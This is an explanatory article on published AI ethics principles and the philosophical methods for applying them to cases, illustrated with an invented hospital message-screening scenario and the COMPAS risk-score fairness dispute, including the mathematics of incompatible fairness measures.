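# AI Ethics Principles and the Social Reality of Ethical Breaches

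## What AI ethics principles say and what counts as a breach

AI ethics principles are general statements of what artificial intelligence should respect or achieve, such as fairness, privacy, transparency or accountability. Governments, companies, universities, professional bodies and campaign groups have published hundreds of documents containing them, most since 2016. Few of these documents have legal force. They serve as guidance for people who build, buy or use AI systems, and often as a public statement of what others may expect from those people.

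A breach is conduct or an event that wrongs people, whether or not it violates a law or a published principle. Each breach happens in a particular setting, such as a benefits office, a courtroom or a school. Its social context, meaning the relationships, institutions, laws, customs and inequalities around it, determines what the act means, whom it harms and how badly. For example, a list of patients' names is routine on a hospital ward, but posting it on a public website would betray the patients. People who draft principles write for all such settings, so they leave out most of this context. Much of the argument about AI ethics principles is over whether anyone can take that context into account when applying the principles to a real case.

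### The wording of two sets of principles

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first AI standard agreed between governments. The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development), a body of 38 mostly wealthy states, convened more than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions, civil society and universities, who met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. Ministers adopted the resulting text in May 2019 and revised it in 2024, by which time 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, had endorsed it, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*. An OECD recommendation is a political commitment and is not legally binding. The motives were partly commercial, as the preamble mentions turning trustworthiness into "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace".

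There are five principles. Under the transparency principle, "AI Actors should commit to transparency and responsible disclosure regarding AI systems." This includes telling people when they are dealing with an AI system and giving those harmed by an output enough information to challenge it. Under the accountability principle, "AI actors should be accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems". Their degree of accountability depends on "their roles, the context", and the state of the art.

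The OECD text defines AI actors as all those who play an active part in a system's lifecycle, from planning and data collection to operation and retirement. The duty-bearers, meaning the people or bodies that have to act under a principle, may therefore include a data supplier, a developer, the agency that bought the system and the clerk who runs it. The text does not divide the work among them. It lists fairness alongside other values, including equality, dignity, privacy, social justice and labour rights, without ranking them. It defines an AI system and its lifecycle but does not define fairness.

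The other set came from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, appointed by the European Commission, which presented its guidelines in April 2019 after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft. The Commission's summary page, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), describes trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and lists seven requirements: human oversight, technical safety, privacy, transparency, non-discrimination and fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. These requirements can differ greatly in how specific they are. On fairness, the sentence "Unfair bias must be avoided" doesn't specify who must avoid it, and readers can apply it only if they already know which biases are unfair. The transparency requirement is more definite. It states that people "need to be aware that they are interacting with an AI system", and a developer could readily check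 whether a product meets that condition.

### How many there are and how far they agree

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, counted 84 documents setting out AI ethics principles, 88% of them released after 2016. Most later reviews build on this count. Private companies issued 19 of the documents and government agencies 18. Universities, international bodies, charities and professional societies each issued fewer, and one federation of trade unions and one political party issued one each. Twenty documents came from the United States and 14 from the United Kingdom, while no African or South American country had issued one on its own. Of the 84, 24 were written for the issuer's own staff or members, 27 were for several groups, and 13 specified no audience.

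The 84 documents contained eleven principles between them. None appeared in every document, and only five appeared in more than half.

| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Some of what Jobin and colleagues counted under it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, disclosure, communication |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | non-discrimination, diversity, access, redress |
| Non-maleficence (not causing harm) | 60 | safety, security, prevention, bodily integrity |
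| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability, acting with integrity |
| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |

The third column matters as much as the second because two documents can count as agreeing on fairness when one is about skewed training data and the other about the right to appeal. Jobin and colleagues noted such differences themselves. Issuers rarely defined responsibility, and they assigned it variously to developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry. It was also unclear which principle should come first, or what to do when two conflict. In their example, removing bias seems to call for ever larger and more varied datasets, while privacy and autonomy call for giving individuals more control over their data.

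A later review, *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023), covered 200 documents from 37 countries, more than double the earlier sample, and sorted their contents into 17 groups of principles. The most common groups largely matched the earlier five, but reliability, safety and security were now prominent too, appearing in 78% of documents. Companies and governments each produced 24% of the documents. Non-binding guidance appeared in 98% and proposals for binding rules in 4.5%; some documents had both. Practical tools for carrying out the principles appeared in 2%.

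Corrêa and colleagues also compare definitions of fairness. The Internet Society, a non-profit, linked it to AI that provides social and economic opportunities for all, while a New Zealand industry forum took it to mean that AI systems do not cause unjust harm. A system that did nothing for a poor district would fail to meet the first definition but could meet the second.

Of the 200 documents, 129 date from 2017 to 2019. Corrêa and colleagues identify scandals of the period as a possible cause of this surge, including Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data for political targeting and the first death caused by a self-driving Uber car. Jobin and colleagues had earlier described expert committees as a response to public fears. They added that issuers wanted to shape AI ethics to suit their own priorities, and that critics suspected companies of using principles to keep regulation away.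 These explanations are compatible, and a count of documents cannot show which mattered most.

Researchers are still drafting AI ethics principles. Lee (2026), in *Supplementing Korean artificial intelligence ethical principles*, merged 37 sources into 17 principles and proposed expanding South Korea's official ten to fourteen. Some principles have also become law. South Korea's AI act, which Lee describes as reflecting the national principles, took effect on 22 January 2026. Knight, McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *Learning about AI ethics from cases*, object that guidelines tend to be broad, with little on how to apply them across different practices, people and places. There are methods for judging a particular case against a general principle, most of them older than AI.

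### The medical ancestry of the list

Much of the vocabulary of AI ethics comes from medicine. In 1974 a US law set up a national commission on research with human subjects. The Belmont Report, which grew out of the commission's 1976 meeting at the Belmont conference centre, rests on three principles: respect for persons, beneficence (acting for the good of others) and justice. In 1979 the ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which covered health care more widely and had four principles: respect for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Justice is a separate principle because a doctor can do good and avoid harm overall while one group of patients gets the benefits and another bears the burdens.

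Beauchamp and Childress called these principles prima facie, meaning that each one binds unless another outweighs it in the case at hand. Two critics, K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert, gave this approach its current name, principlism. They complained that principles taken from rival moral theories have no systematic relation to one another and often lead to conflicting conclusions.

Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) made the connection to AI explicit in *AI4People*. They reviewed 47 principles from six prominent documents and found that the four medical principles covered most of their content. Privacy, for instance, went under non-maleficence. They added a fifth principle, explicability, which includes both "how does it work?" and "who is responsible for the way it works?". They argued that without it, nobody could tell whether a system was meeting the other four. The overlap does not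 prove that AI principles came from medical ones, because most moral advice on any subject would fit under four headings this broad.

The same authors noticed limits to the medical analogy. They could not always tell from the documents whether the makers of AI or the technology itself should refrain from harm. They also asked whether we are the patient or the doctor in relation to AI, and answered that it depends on who "we" are, since a small fraction of humanity designs systems that change the lives of nearly everyone else. Unlike clinicians, many AI developers have no patient and no profession with duties towards one, which is relevant to why organisations adopt principles and then do not act on them.

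### Breaches, incidents and hazards

The most common technical term for things going wrong with AI is "incident". As defined in the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, an AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads "directly or indirectly" to harm of one of four kinds:

- injury to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
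- violation of human rights, or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Experts and officials spent more than 18 months on these definitions, which the OECD now uses to sort news reports, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Because unrecorded incidents can't be studied, "incident" below means a recorded one.

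The definition of an incident does not require wrongdoing. Suppose a hospital has tested a program for reading scans, trained its staff and kept a radiologist in charge, but the program misses a tumour because of a hardware fault that no reasonable check would have found. The delay in treatment harms the patient. This is an incident, though it may be nobody's fault. If a technician had found the hardware fault before any patient was harmed, it would have been a hazard.

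A breach can also occur without an incident or a crime. Suppose a widow writes to a bank about her late husband's account, and the bank has set up its chatbot to pose as a sympathetic employee called Anna. The country's law does not require the bank to disclose that Anna is a chatbot. The widow finds out a week later. The bank has wronged her by deceiving her at a bad moment, though the deception is hard to fit under any of the four harms. It is also contrary to the OECD principle on transparency, but it would be wrong even if that principle did not exist. The EU expert group left room for cases like this by listing "lawful" and "ethical" separately. Floridi and colleagues likewise treat compliance with the law as the minimum requirement, and note that society may reject conduct that is "legally unquestionable".

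A company can also depart from its principles without wronging anyone. For example, if it publishes a promised annual transparency report three weeks late, it wrongs nobody in most circumstances.

### What a breach can show about a principle

The six possible findings below describe what a breach can reveal about the principles that applied, or should have applied. They are a working classification made for the cases in later sections, not an established scheme, and those sections apply it to each case. The example used here is a hypothetical university that has published a set of AI principles and uses proctoring software, which watches students through their webcams during exams and flags possible cheating.

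- The principle did not cover the case. The software films a student's younger brother asleep in the same room, and the university's privacy principle concerns only students and staff.
- The principle was unclear. The software loses track of dark-skinned faces more often and flags those students more, while the university maintains that one threshold for everybody is what it meant by fairness.
- The principle conflicted with another. To learn whether the flags fall unequally, the university would need records of its students' race, which its privacy principle forbids it to collect.
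- The principle was not followed. The university promised that a person would review every flag before any accusation, and in the busiest week of the year staff sent the accusations out unread.
- People followed the principle and harm still occurred. Staff review each flag with care and explain it fully, and a student with a tic disorder still has to defend herself five times in one term.
- The principle worked. A student wrongly accused of cheating uses the appeal that the accountability principle guarantees, and the university clears her and corrects her record.

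Several findings can be true of the same case. The student who wins her appeal may have needed it only because nobody reviewed her flag. In that case, one principle was not followed and another worked. The findings also call for different repairs. Better drafting can close a gap or clarify a vague word, but it will not make anyone review the flags.

The first two findings can be hard to tell apart. Terms such as "human rights" and "social justice" are so broad that a generous reader can fit almost any wrong under them, so an apparent gap in principles as general as the OECD's will usually turn out to be a lack of clarity. Real gaps are easier to find in narrower texts, like the university's. Drafters sometimes foresaw conflicts between principles. *European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), a summary of the EU guidelines, notes that the expert group itself gave predictive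 policing, the use of data to forecast crime, as a case in which autonomy and the prevention of harm may have to be traded off. The group added that some rights, including human dignity, are absolute and cannot be traded off.

The last finding is the hardest to document. If the university's reviewers catch a mistaken flag before anyone makes an accusation, the student may never hear of it, and no journalist will report it.

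## How a general principle is meant to reach a particular case

Philosophers have proposed several methods for using a general principle to judge a particular case, though some doubt that sound judgement needs principles at all. The methods are easiest to compare on a single case, so this section uses an invented one.

A hospital's patients write to their clinics through an online portal, mostly about prescriptions, appointments and test results. Clinic staff can take three days to open a message. The hospital's board is considering an AI tool that would read every message on arrival and alert a crisis nurse whenever the wording suggests a risk of suicide. The nurse would then phone the patient. Nobody asked the patients about this when they signed up. One of them, Ruth, has written to the skin clinic about a rash and added at the end that she often hopes not to wake up. The hospital has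 published two relevant principles, that it will protect patients' privacy and that it will prevent serious harm to them where it can.

### Deduction from a rule

Deduction needs a rule without exceptions and a description of the facts. If the facts fall under the rule, the verdict follows. Suppose the board reads its privacy principle as the rule that nobody may use patients' messages for a purpose the patients have not agreed to. The patients have not agreed to suicide screening, so the rule forbids the tool. But if the board reads its other principle as the rule that the hospital must take every available step to prevent a patient's suicide, the hospital has to install the tool. Both inferences are valid, but the board can't act on both.

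The board could rank the rules and satisfy the top one completely before considering the next. *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* (Furlan, 2024) lists several philosophers who have done this. Tristram Engelhardt put autonomy above beneficence, which would presumably keep the tool away from Ruth's message until she consented. Bernard Gert, Charles Culver and K. Danner Clouser gave priority to non-maleficence instead. A board would need a further argument to choose between these rankings.

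Even a single rule can be hard to apply. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that human language always leaves rules somewhat open, so people have to interpret them. For example, they may have to decide whether software "uses" a message if it scans the text and keeps nothing, or whether suicide screening is a new purpose or part of the care Ruth signed up for. Beauchamp (2003), in *The Nature of Applied Ethics*, doubted that applied ethics is just the application of general theories to problems, since principles seem to need supplementing with model cases, data and the experience of organisations. A defender of strict rules can reply that plenty of conduct can be judged without these additions. If the hospital forbids its staff to sell patients' messages to advertisers, a clerk can obey the rule and an auditor can check.

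### Balancing

In 1930 the British philosopher W. D. Ross proposed a way to reason when duties conflict. He listed six basic kinds of duty: those arising from one's own past acts (keeping promises and repairing wrongs), those arising from what others have done, and duties of justice, beneficence, self-improvement and non-maleficence. No duty always takes priority, so when two conflict, the person deciding judges which is weightier in that case. The outweighed duty still counts. Beauchamp and Childress built their four medical principles on this model.

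In favor of privacy, the hospital's board would consider that patients wrote in confidence to one clinic and that a false alarm means an unwelcome phone call. In favor of screening, it would consider that death is irreversible, that three days may be too long to wait, and that the nurse is bound by confidentiality anyway. The board could plausibly conclude that preventing harm matters more here and that the hospital may use the tool. Because privacy still matters, the board should also tell patients about the screening and let only the nurse see flagged messages.

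Andes, Lau and colleagues (2024), in *A Rossian Method for Applying Principles in AI*, applied balancing to a proposal for smart lampposts that would recognise faces and record sound in the street. Beneficence favours installing them because they could help the police detect gunshots and identify suspects. Autonomy counts against it because there is no clear way to record only passers-by who have given informed consent. Andes and colleagues conclude that autonomy "seems intuitively stronger", so installing the lampposts would be wrong.

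Critics object to the reliance on intuition. The American philosopher Henry Richardson criticized balancing for its "arbitrariness and lack of rational grounding". A reader who cares more about safety on the streets than anonymity learns little from the lamppost case except that Andes and colleagues disagree. The hospital's board could split in the same way if one member has lost a brother to suicide and another has had her medical records leaked. Andes and colleagues reply that some disagreement may be impossible to remove, but that the method at least narrows it to which duty is stronger, which people can then discuss. That helps, but a board that has to vote still needs a reason to give one duty more weight than the other.

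### Clouser and Gert's checklist charge

In 1990 Clouser and Gert made the broader complaint that the four medical principles are only a checklist of concerns, or a set of chapter headings, with no theory beneath them. Annoni (2026) reconstructs their argument in *Principlism, common morality and the normative independence of biomedical ethics*. On this account, John Stuart Mill's principle of utility is shorthand for a whole moral theory, so anyone unsure how to apply it can go back to the theory. Beauchamp and Childress took ideas from several theories without keeping the theories themselves. Their principle of justice, for instance, directs people to care about fair distribution but includes no account of which distributions are fair. A hospital board with such a checklist would note that the tool affects Ruth's autonomy and welfare, that false alarms do harm, and that the software may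 work less well for patients who write poor English, but the board would be no closer to a decision.

In Gert, Clouser and Culver's alternative, a person first describes the case using only features that everyone could understand, then asks what would follow if everyone knew that this kind of act was allowed. If everyone knew that hospitals could screen messages without telling patients, many patients would stop writing frankly and the screening would be much less useful. Reasonable people would probably still disagree about whether to allow screening that patients had been told about. Gert and his co-authors class such conduct as morally controversial, so their system would leave the hospital with a choice as well.

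In the eighth edition of their book, Beauchamp and Childress concede that unspecified principles are a way of classifying moral norms, and they deny having built a general moral theory. They argue in defence that nobody starts from bare principles. Doctors already have shared social norms, laws, professional codes and intuitions about cases, and they adjust all of these until they fit together, a process called wide reflective equilibrium.

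They also rejected the charge that preventing harm and doing good are mostly ideals that morality encourages but does not require. Gert accepted a duty to help when a child collapses in your arms, and health workers take on positive duties with their jobs. For the board, this means that a hospital that could prevent Ruth's death but chose not to try would have failed in a duty.

Annoni finds the defence incomplete because it shows where the principles get their content but not why anyone should accept that content as binding, particularly when the professionals who interpret a principle have an interest in the result. A hospital board has such an interest when it decides how much of its own patients' privacy to set aside.

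### Specification

Beauchamp and Childress relied on balancing in their first editions. Later they put specification first and kept balancing for the conflicts that remained. They took the method from Richardson, who had set it out in 1990. In Furlan's account, a narrower norm specifies a general one if it meets three conditions:

- Any act that satisfies the narrower norm also satisfies the general one, when both are read as if they had no exceptions.
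- The added words have substance, such as who acts, when, where, how, by what means or for what purpose, and do not merely create an exception.
- The added words are relevant to the general norm.

The board might specify its privacy principle to say that the hospital protects the privacy of patients' messages by screening them for suicide risk only with the patient's consent, showing flagged messages only to the crisis nurse, and deleting the results after 30 days. It might specify the other principle as a duty to phone, within an hour, any patient whose screened message suggests a risk. The two norms no longer conflict, and the hospital may screen messages only from patients who agree. If Ruth has not agreed, no one reads her message until the skin clinic does.

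A less careful draft would be "protect patients' privacy except where there is a risk of suicide". This only adds an exception to the original norm, so a nurse who read the messages of a patient at risk of suicide, against the patient's will, could comply with the new norm while violating the old one.

The trouble with specification is that another committee could draft a different version. It might write that the hospital protects privacy by keeping messages within the care team, and then count the software and the crisis nurse as members of that team. This version also narrows the principle and adds relevant detail, but it lets the hospital screen Ruth's message without asking her. Furlan objects that supporters of specification have no fully developed way to compare rival versions. He adds that drafters may already have decided which principle matters more, in which case they have balanced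 the principles first and then written down the result. He also doubts that a specified norm can both satisfy the original norm and change its content, as Richardson wanted.

Beauchamp and Childress would test rival versions of the norm by reflective equilibrium, preferring the one that fits better with everything else people believe after reflection. For example, few patients would accept that any software a hospital buys becomes part of their care team. Writing the norm down also helps, because Ruth can read and dispute a clause about consent but not a weighing done in a board member's head. Two committees could still each reach a coherent view and disagree, especially if neither includes patients.

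### Casuistry

Casuists start from paradigm cases, on which nearly everyone agrees, and ask which of them a new case most resembles. Jesuit writers developed the method most fully between about 1550 and 1650, when they used it to advise on matters of conscience. It fell into disrepute after Blaise Pascal accused the Jesuits of excusing the sins of the rich. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin revived it in a 1988 book, arguing that the problem had been its abuse and not the method itself.

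Two such cases could help the hospital decide. In the first, a receptionist opening messages finds a suicide note and should obviously get help at once. In the second, a ward manager secretly opens patients' letters to their families to look for signs of despair, which is obviously wrong. Ruth's message is closer to the suicide note, because she addressed it to the hospital and somebody there was going to read it anyway. On this comparison, the hospital may screen messages to its clinics but not a forum where patients write to one another, because screening the forum is more like opening their letters.

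But another casuist could point out that Ruth never expected anyone to search her messages for signs of mental illness, just as the patients on the ward never expected anyone to open their letters. Both similarities are real, and casuists need a standard for deciding which ones matter. Furlan notes that this is easier in theories with a single basic value, since that value supplies the standard. For a utilitarian, two cases are alike if they have similar effects on happiness.

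Casuists reply that people learn which similarities matter from the paradigm cases, as lawyers learn from precedents. Jonsen also accepted that maxims such as "do no harm" are principles narrowed to fit a topic, and that casuistry and specification need each other. This makes casuistry more workable but less of an alternative to principles. Case-based methods built for AI also need a standard for judging which similarities matter.

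### Moral particularism

The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy holds that moral thought does not depend on principles. His main argument is the holism of reasons, the idea that a fact may count for an act in one case, against it in another, and not at all in a third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark, where the humor is often a reason to make it but may be no reason if the remark is also offensive. In particularist terms, a defeater is a circumstance that cancels a reason, and an enabler is one that allows a fact to count as a reason. Dancy rejects Ross's view that breaking a promise always counts against an act, even when something else outweighs it.

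Ruth wrote in confidence, which would normally count against letting anyone new read her message. But suppose she wrote to the skin clinic because she wanted someone at the hospital to know and could not tell her family. Then the fact that she wrote in confidence is a reason for the nurse to read the message and call. A particularist would look closely at this hospital and its patients, and might approve the tool here but reject the same software at a hospital that responds to such alerts by sending the police. They would also want the nurse to read each flagged message in full before acting on it.

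Brad Hooker, a defender of principles, objects that people cooperate only if they can predict what others will do. Ruth, for example, needs some idea of what the hospital will do with her message before she decides what to write. Dancy answers that people can judge case by case and still be predictable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes predictability as a matter of degree and calls it plausible that someone who rejects all rules is less predictable than someone who has absorbed some. Much of the research comparing rules with expert judgement in other fields favours the rules, which gives Hooker some support, although that research is about forecasting outcomes, a different task from judging what is right.

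Another risk is special pleading, in which people sincerely judge each case in their own favour. A hospital short of nurses might keep finding that this particular patient did not need a call. Dancy's remedy is to re-examine the reasons in the case as carefully as possible. His critics doubt that this would help much, given human nature, and think a principle adopted in advance would be a better safeguard.

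Holism does not refute principles by itself, because a sufficiently detailed rule could list when confidentiality counts against reading a message and when it does not. Generalists, who defend principles, think such a list could be finite. Furlan argues that however long the list grows, there will be a case where applying it mechanically would be wrong. Much of the debate depends on this point, and invented cases are unlikely to settle it.

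### Conflicts between principles in AI ethics

AI ethics adopted the medical principles along with their difficulties. *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019) observes that phrases like "social good" attract wide agreement because they commit people to very little. Narrower principles guide action, but fewer people accept them. If a company promises not to develop autonomous weapons, others can hold it to that promise, but the promise applies to only one sector and many people oppose it. Broad terms can also hide disagreement, as when people who all endorse fairness define it in incompatible ways.

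Whittlestone and colleagues propose that the field study tensions, meaning conflicts in which people seem to have to give up one important value or goal to achieve another. They describe four: better services against privacy and autonomy, accurate predictions against fair treatment, personalised services against solidarity between citizens, and convenient automation against human skill and dignity. Their example of the first is Google DeepMind's work with the Royal Free Hospital in London, where the goal of diagnosing acute kidney injury earlier conflicted with the privacy of patients' data. They hope researchers could learn enough from comparing many such cases to write standards that fit different settings.

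Whittlestone and colleagues also separate strict trade-offs, in which more of one value always means less of another, from practical tensions that better technology or institutions might remove. The invented hospital's problem is partly practical. Software on Ruth's own phone could offer her a crisis line's number without sending anything to the hospital, so she would lose little privacy. A strict trade-off remains for patients who would ignore the number but might have answered a nurse's call. For strict trade-offs, they recommend extensive public engagement, because cost-benefit figures often hide value judgements. Practical tensions call for more research, though patients might die while the hospital waited. These distinctions would clarify the board's question, but the board would still have to decide.

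In *A proposal for more useful AI ethics*, Braus (2026) argues that principlism combines its principles ad hoc, which makes conflicts and inconsistent verdicts inevitable. He proposes settling conflicts by putting one principle above the others. This principle is compassion, which requires people to minimise suffering. The hospital would then compare the suffering that prompt calls prevent with the distress that false alarms and surveillance cause. This is clearer than weighing privacy against harm by intuition. But patients who never discovered the screening would feel no distress about it, so a board that counted only suffering might prefer to keep it secret, even though many people would think the secrecy made the screening worse.

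Some defenders of principlism in AI governance argue that principles are useful beyond deciding cases because they change the culture of a profession. Medicine once ran largely on the assumption that the doctor knows best, and the principle of respect for autonomy helped to change that. A doctor who has absorbed this principle will make sure that a patient understands an operation, while another doctor might only collect a signature. Engineers who cared about privacy might likewise think of running the hospital's software on patients' phones before any rule required it. On this view, principles work alongside regulation and make people more willing to comply with it. The argument depends on a comparison with medicine, and evidence of how AI developers behave would strengthen it.

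### A current example of specification

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, accept that principles alone are too abstract and open to inconsistent readings, and treat this as a reason to make them more specific. They study chatbots that talk like a caring person. They first describe five situations where a chatbot's sympathetic reply could do serious harm: physical, emotional, cognitive, relational, and one concerning autonomy. They then set out seven principles: the four from medical ethics, respect, the promotion of human relationships, and extra protection for groups such as minors.

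The principles become requirements for each situation. In the cognitive situation, where a conversation might mislead the user, the chatbot should prefer accuracy to agreement, state its uncertainty, and acknowledge what the user has experienced without elaborating on unverifiable beliefs. In the relational situation, where a user has become attached to the chatbot, it should avoid endearments and claims of exclusive intimacy.

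Under the principles on physical danger, an imminent threat to a user's life overrides every other aim, and the chatbot should interrupt the conversation, state the urgency plainly and direct the user to emergency help. A person living with a long-term illness instead needs practical support, privacy, and no automatic transfer to a crisis service. A system should also infer only what its response requires and let each assessment expire. This would bar the hospital's tool from putting a permanent "suicidal" label on Ruth's record.

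It would still be hard to tell which kind of danger Ruth is in, since her one sentence could come from an immediate crisis or from years of pain. For users with a long-term illness, Xu and colleagues leave the weighing of safety against autonomy and privacy to "contextual judgement", so their specification still ends in balancing. Some of their requirements, such as limiting the intensity and length of emotional exchanges, need more detail before an engineer could test them. Most are also addressed to "the system", which leaves unclear whether the developer or the company running the chatbot is responsible for meeting them. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that current systems cannot reliably do what the framework requires. The framework is a good example of how to specify principles, but it is not yet evidence that doing so prevents harm.

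### What each method predicts about real breaches

These theories are mostly older than the AI incidents that later sections examine, so the predictions here are inferences from the theories. If deduction is enough, most breaches should be failures to follow a clear rule that investigators can easily find. If the difficulty lies in balancing principles, the records should show people who faced two conflicting principles and gave one too little weight, and observers should still disagree about the right weight after learning the facts. If Clouser and Gert are right, people on both sides of a dispute should be able to cite the same principle.

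Supporters of specification would expect many breaches to result from principles that lack detail, such as who has to act or for what purpose. They would also expect adding that detail to make similar breaches rarer. A case in which people followed a detailed principle and harm still occurred would count against their view.

Casuists would expect people to recognise a breach by its likeness to earlier ones, and to agree that it was wrong before they agree on which principle it violated. Particularists would expect the same act to wrong someone in one setting but not in another. They would also expect harm even where people had followed detailed principles, because of some circumstance nobody had thought to list. Their case would be much weaker if the same few circumstances kept recurring, since the principles could then include them.

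## Fairness in criminal risk scores: one principle, incompatible requirements

COMPAS is a commercial program that predicts whether a criminal defendant will offend again. In 2016 its American developer, Northpointe, entered a public dispute over whether the program was unfair to Black defendants. Both sides appealed to fairness and used the same court records. Clouser and Gert's criticism of principles gives reason to expect disputes in which opponents cite the same principle. But this one also had a mathematical cause, because the two sides wanted kinds of equality that COMPAS could not provide at the same time.

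### The dispute over COMPAS

In Broward County, Florida, most people booked into jail answered a COMPAS questionnaire. COMPAS turned their answers into several scores from 1 to 10, including one for the risk of recidivism (committing a new offence). Scores of 1 to 4 counted as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The county used the scores mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial, so a mistaken score could help keep an unconvicted person in jail.

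The dispute began in May 2016 with *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the American non-profit newsroom ProPublica. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request, matched them to criminal records, and counted any new arrest within two years as recidivism, except for traffic tickets and some minor violations. They grouped medium and high scores as "higher risk". The table gives their counts for Black and white defendants.

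| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk score, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher-risk score, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low-risk score, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low-risk score, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |

COMPAS more often overestimated the risk of Black defendants and more often underestimated that of white defendants. Among defendants with no new arrest, 45% of Black defendants had received a higher-risk score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those with a new arrest, 28% of Black defendants had received a low score, compared with 48% of white defendants.

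Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same risk for everyone. Among defendants with higher-risk scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again, so a judge could read the score the same way for both groups. The company called the unequal error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores are distributed differently.

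ProPublica replied that this was the view of Northpointe's customers, mainly judges, and that defendants would see it differently. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's.

The two sides' percentages are easy to confuse, and ProPublica confused them in this same answer. It described 45% as the share of higher-risk Black defendants whom COMPAS had misclassified. That share was actually 37%, the proportion of Black defendants with higher-risk scores who had no new arrest, compared with 41% for white defendants. The 45% is the share of Black defendants with no new arrest who had received higher-risk scores. A judge looking at a score wants to know what share of people with that score have no new arrest, while a defendant who is not going to reoffend has more reason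 to care how often such defendants are scored as higher-risk.

### Why the two kinds of equality conflict

Four quantities are enough to state the problem. A "flag" here means a higher-risk score.

- Prevalence (p) is the share of a group who go on to have a new arrest. It was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have a new arrest.
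- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people with no new arrest whom the tool flagged.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool did not flag.

Northpointe wanted PPV to be equal across groups, while ProPublica objected that FPR and FNR were not. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that one equation connects all four quantities. It follows from counting the people in a group of size N:

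1. The number with a new arrest is pN. The tool flags all of them except the share it misses, which makes p × (1 − FNR) × N correct flags.
2. A share PPV of all flags are correct and a share 1 − PPV are wrong. For every correct flag there are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying this by the number of correct flags gives the number of false positives.
3. FPR is the number of false positives divided by the (1 − p)N people who have no new arrest. N cancels out, which leaves:

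FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group p is 0.5, so 500 people will be rearrested, and the tool flags 300 of them. Since 60% of its flags are correct, it flags 500 people in all, including 200 of the 500 who will not be rearrested, so the FPR is 0.40. In the second group p is 0.3. The tool correctly flags 180 of the 300 people who will be rearrested and wrongly flags 120 of the other 700, an FPR of about 0.17. A person who will not be rearrested is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, although the tool is equally reliable for both groups by Northpointe's measure and misses the same share of those who will be rearrested.

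A designer can choose which quantity to leave unequal. Chouldechova calculated that if COMPAS kept PPV equal and lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white level, the false negative rate for Black defendants would have to rise from 28% to around 70%. The tool would then miss most of the Black defendants who were later arrested again. She thought it might sometimes be better to let PPV differ, for example by setting a separate cut-off for each group. Two defendants with the same score could then receive different labels because of their race, which many people would also call unfair.

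Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that state a probability. They required three things:

- In each group, a score of 30% should mean that 30% of the people with that score reoffend.
- The average score of people who reoffend should be the same in both groups.
- The average score of people who do not reoffend should be the same in both groups.

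A scoring method can meet all three requirements only if the groups have equal prevalence or prediction is perfect. Even with equal prevalence, a badly designed tool could make more mistakes about one group. For yes-or-no flags, Chouldechova's equation allows slightly less than perfect prediction. The tool may miss some reoffenders if it misses an equal share in each group and no flag is ever wrong, which makes FPR zero in both groups.

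Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a method can nearly meet all three requirements only if prevalence is nearly equal across groups or prediction is nearly perfect. Their proof does not depend on how anyone produces the scores, so it also applies to a judge who estimates risk without software.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends the problem beyond these measures by proving that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify a model as fair. It also shows that approximate fairness is possible, and works out how much predictive information a designer must give up to get closer to fairness.

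### What the mathematics leaves undecided

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that someone must weigh false positives against false negatives to turn a risk score into a decision. The equation does not determine which mistake is worse. Suppose releasing a person who reoffends is c times as bad as jailing one who would not have. Jail then does less expected harm than release only when the risk of reoffending is above 1/(1 + c).

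Chouldechova cites estimates of c, which is how many times worse it is to release a dangerous person than to jail a harmless one, from 2.6 to more than 15. The lowest estimate puts the cut-off for jailing someone at a 28% risk of a new arrest, and an estimate of 15 puts it at about 6%. In Broward County, 31% of defendants with low scores were arrested again, so a court that accepted even the lowest estimate would have grounds to jail many of them. Someone who thinks jailing a harmless person is twice as bad as releasing a dangerous one would put the cut-off at 67%.

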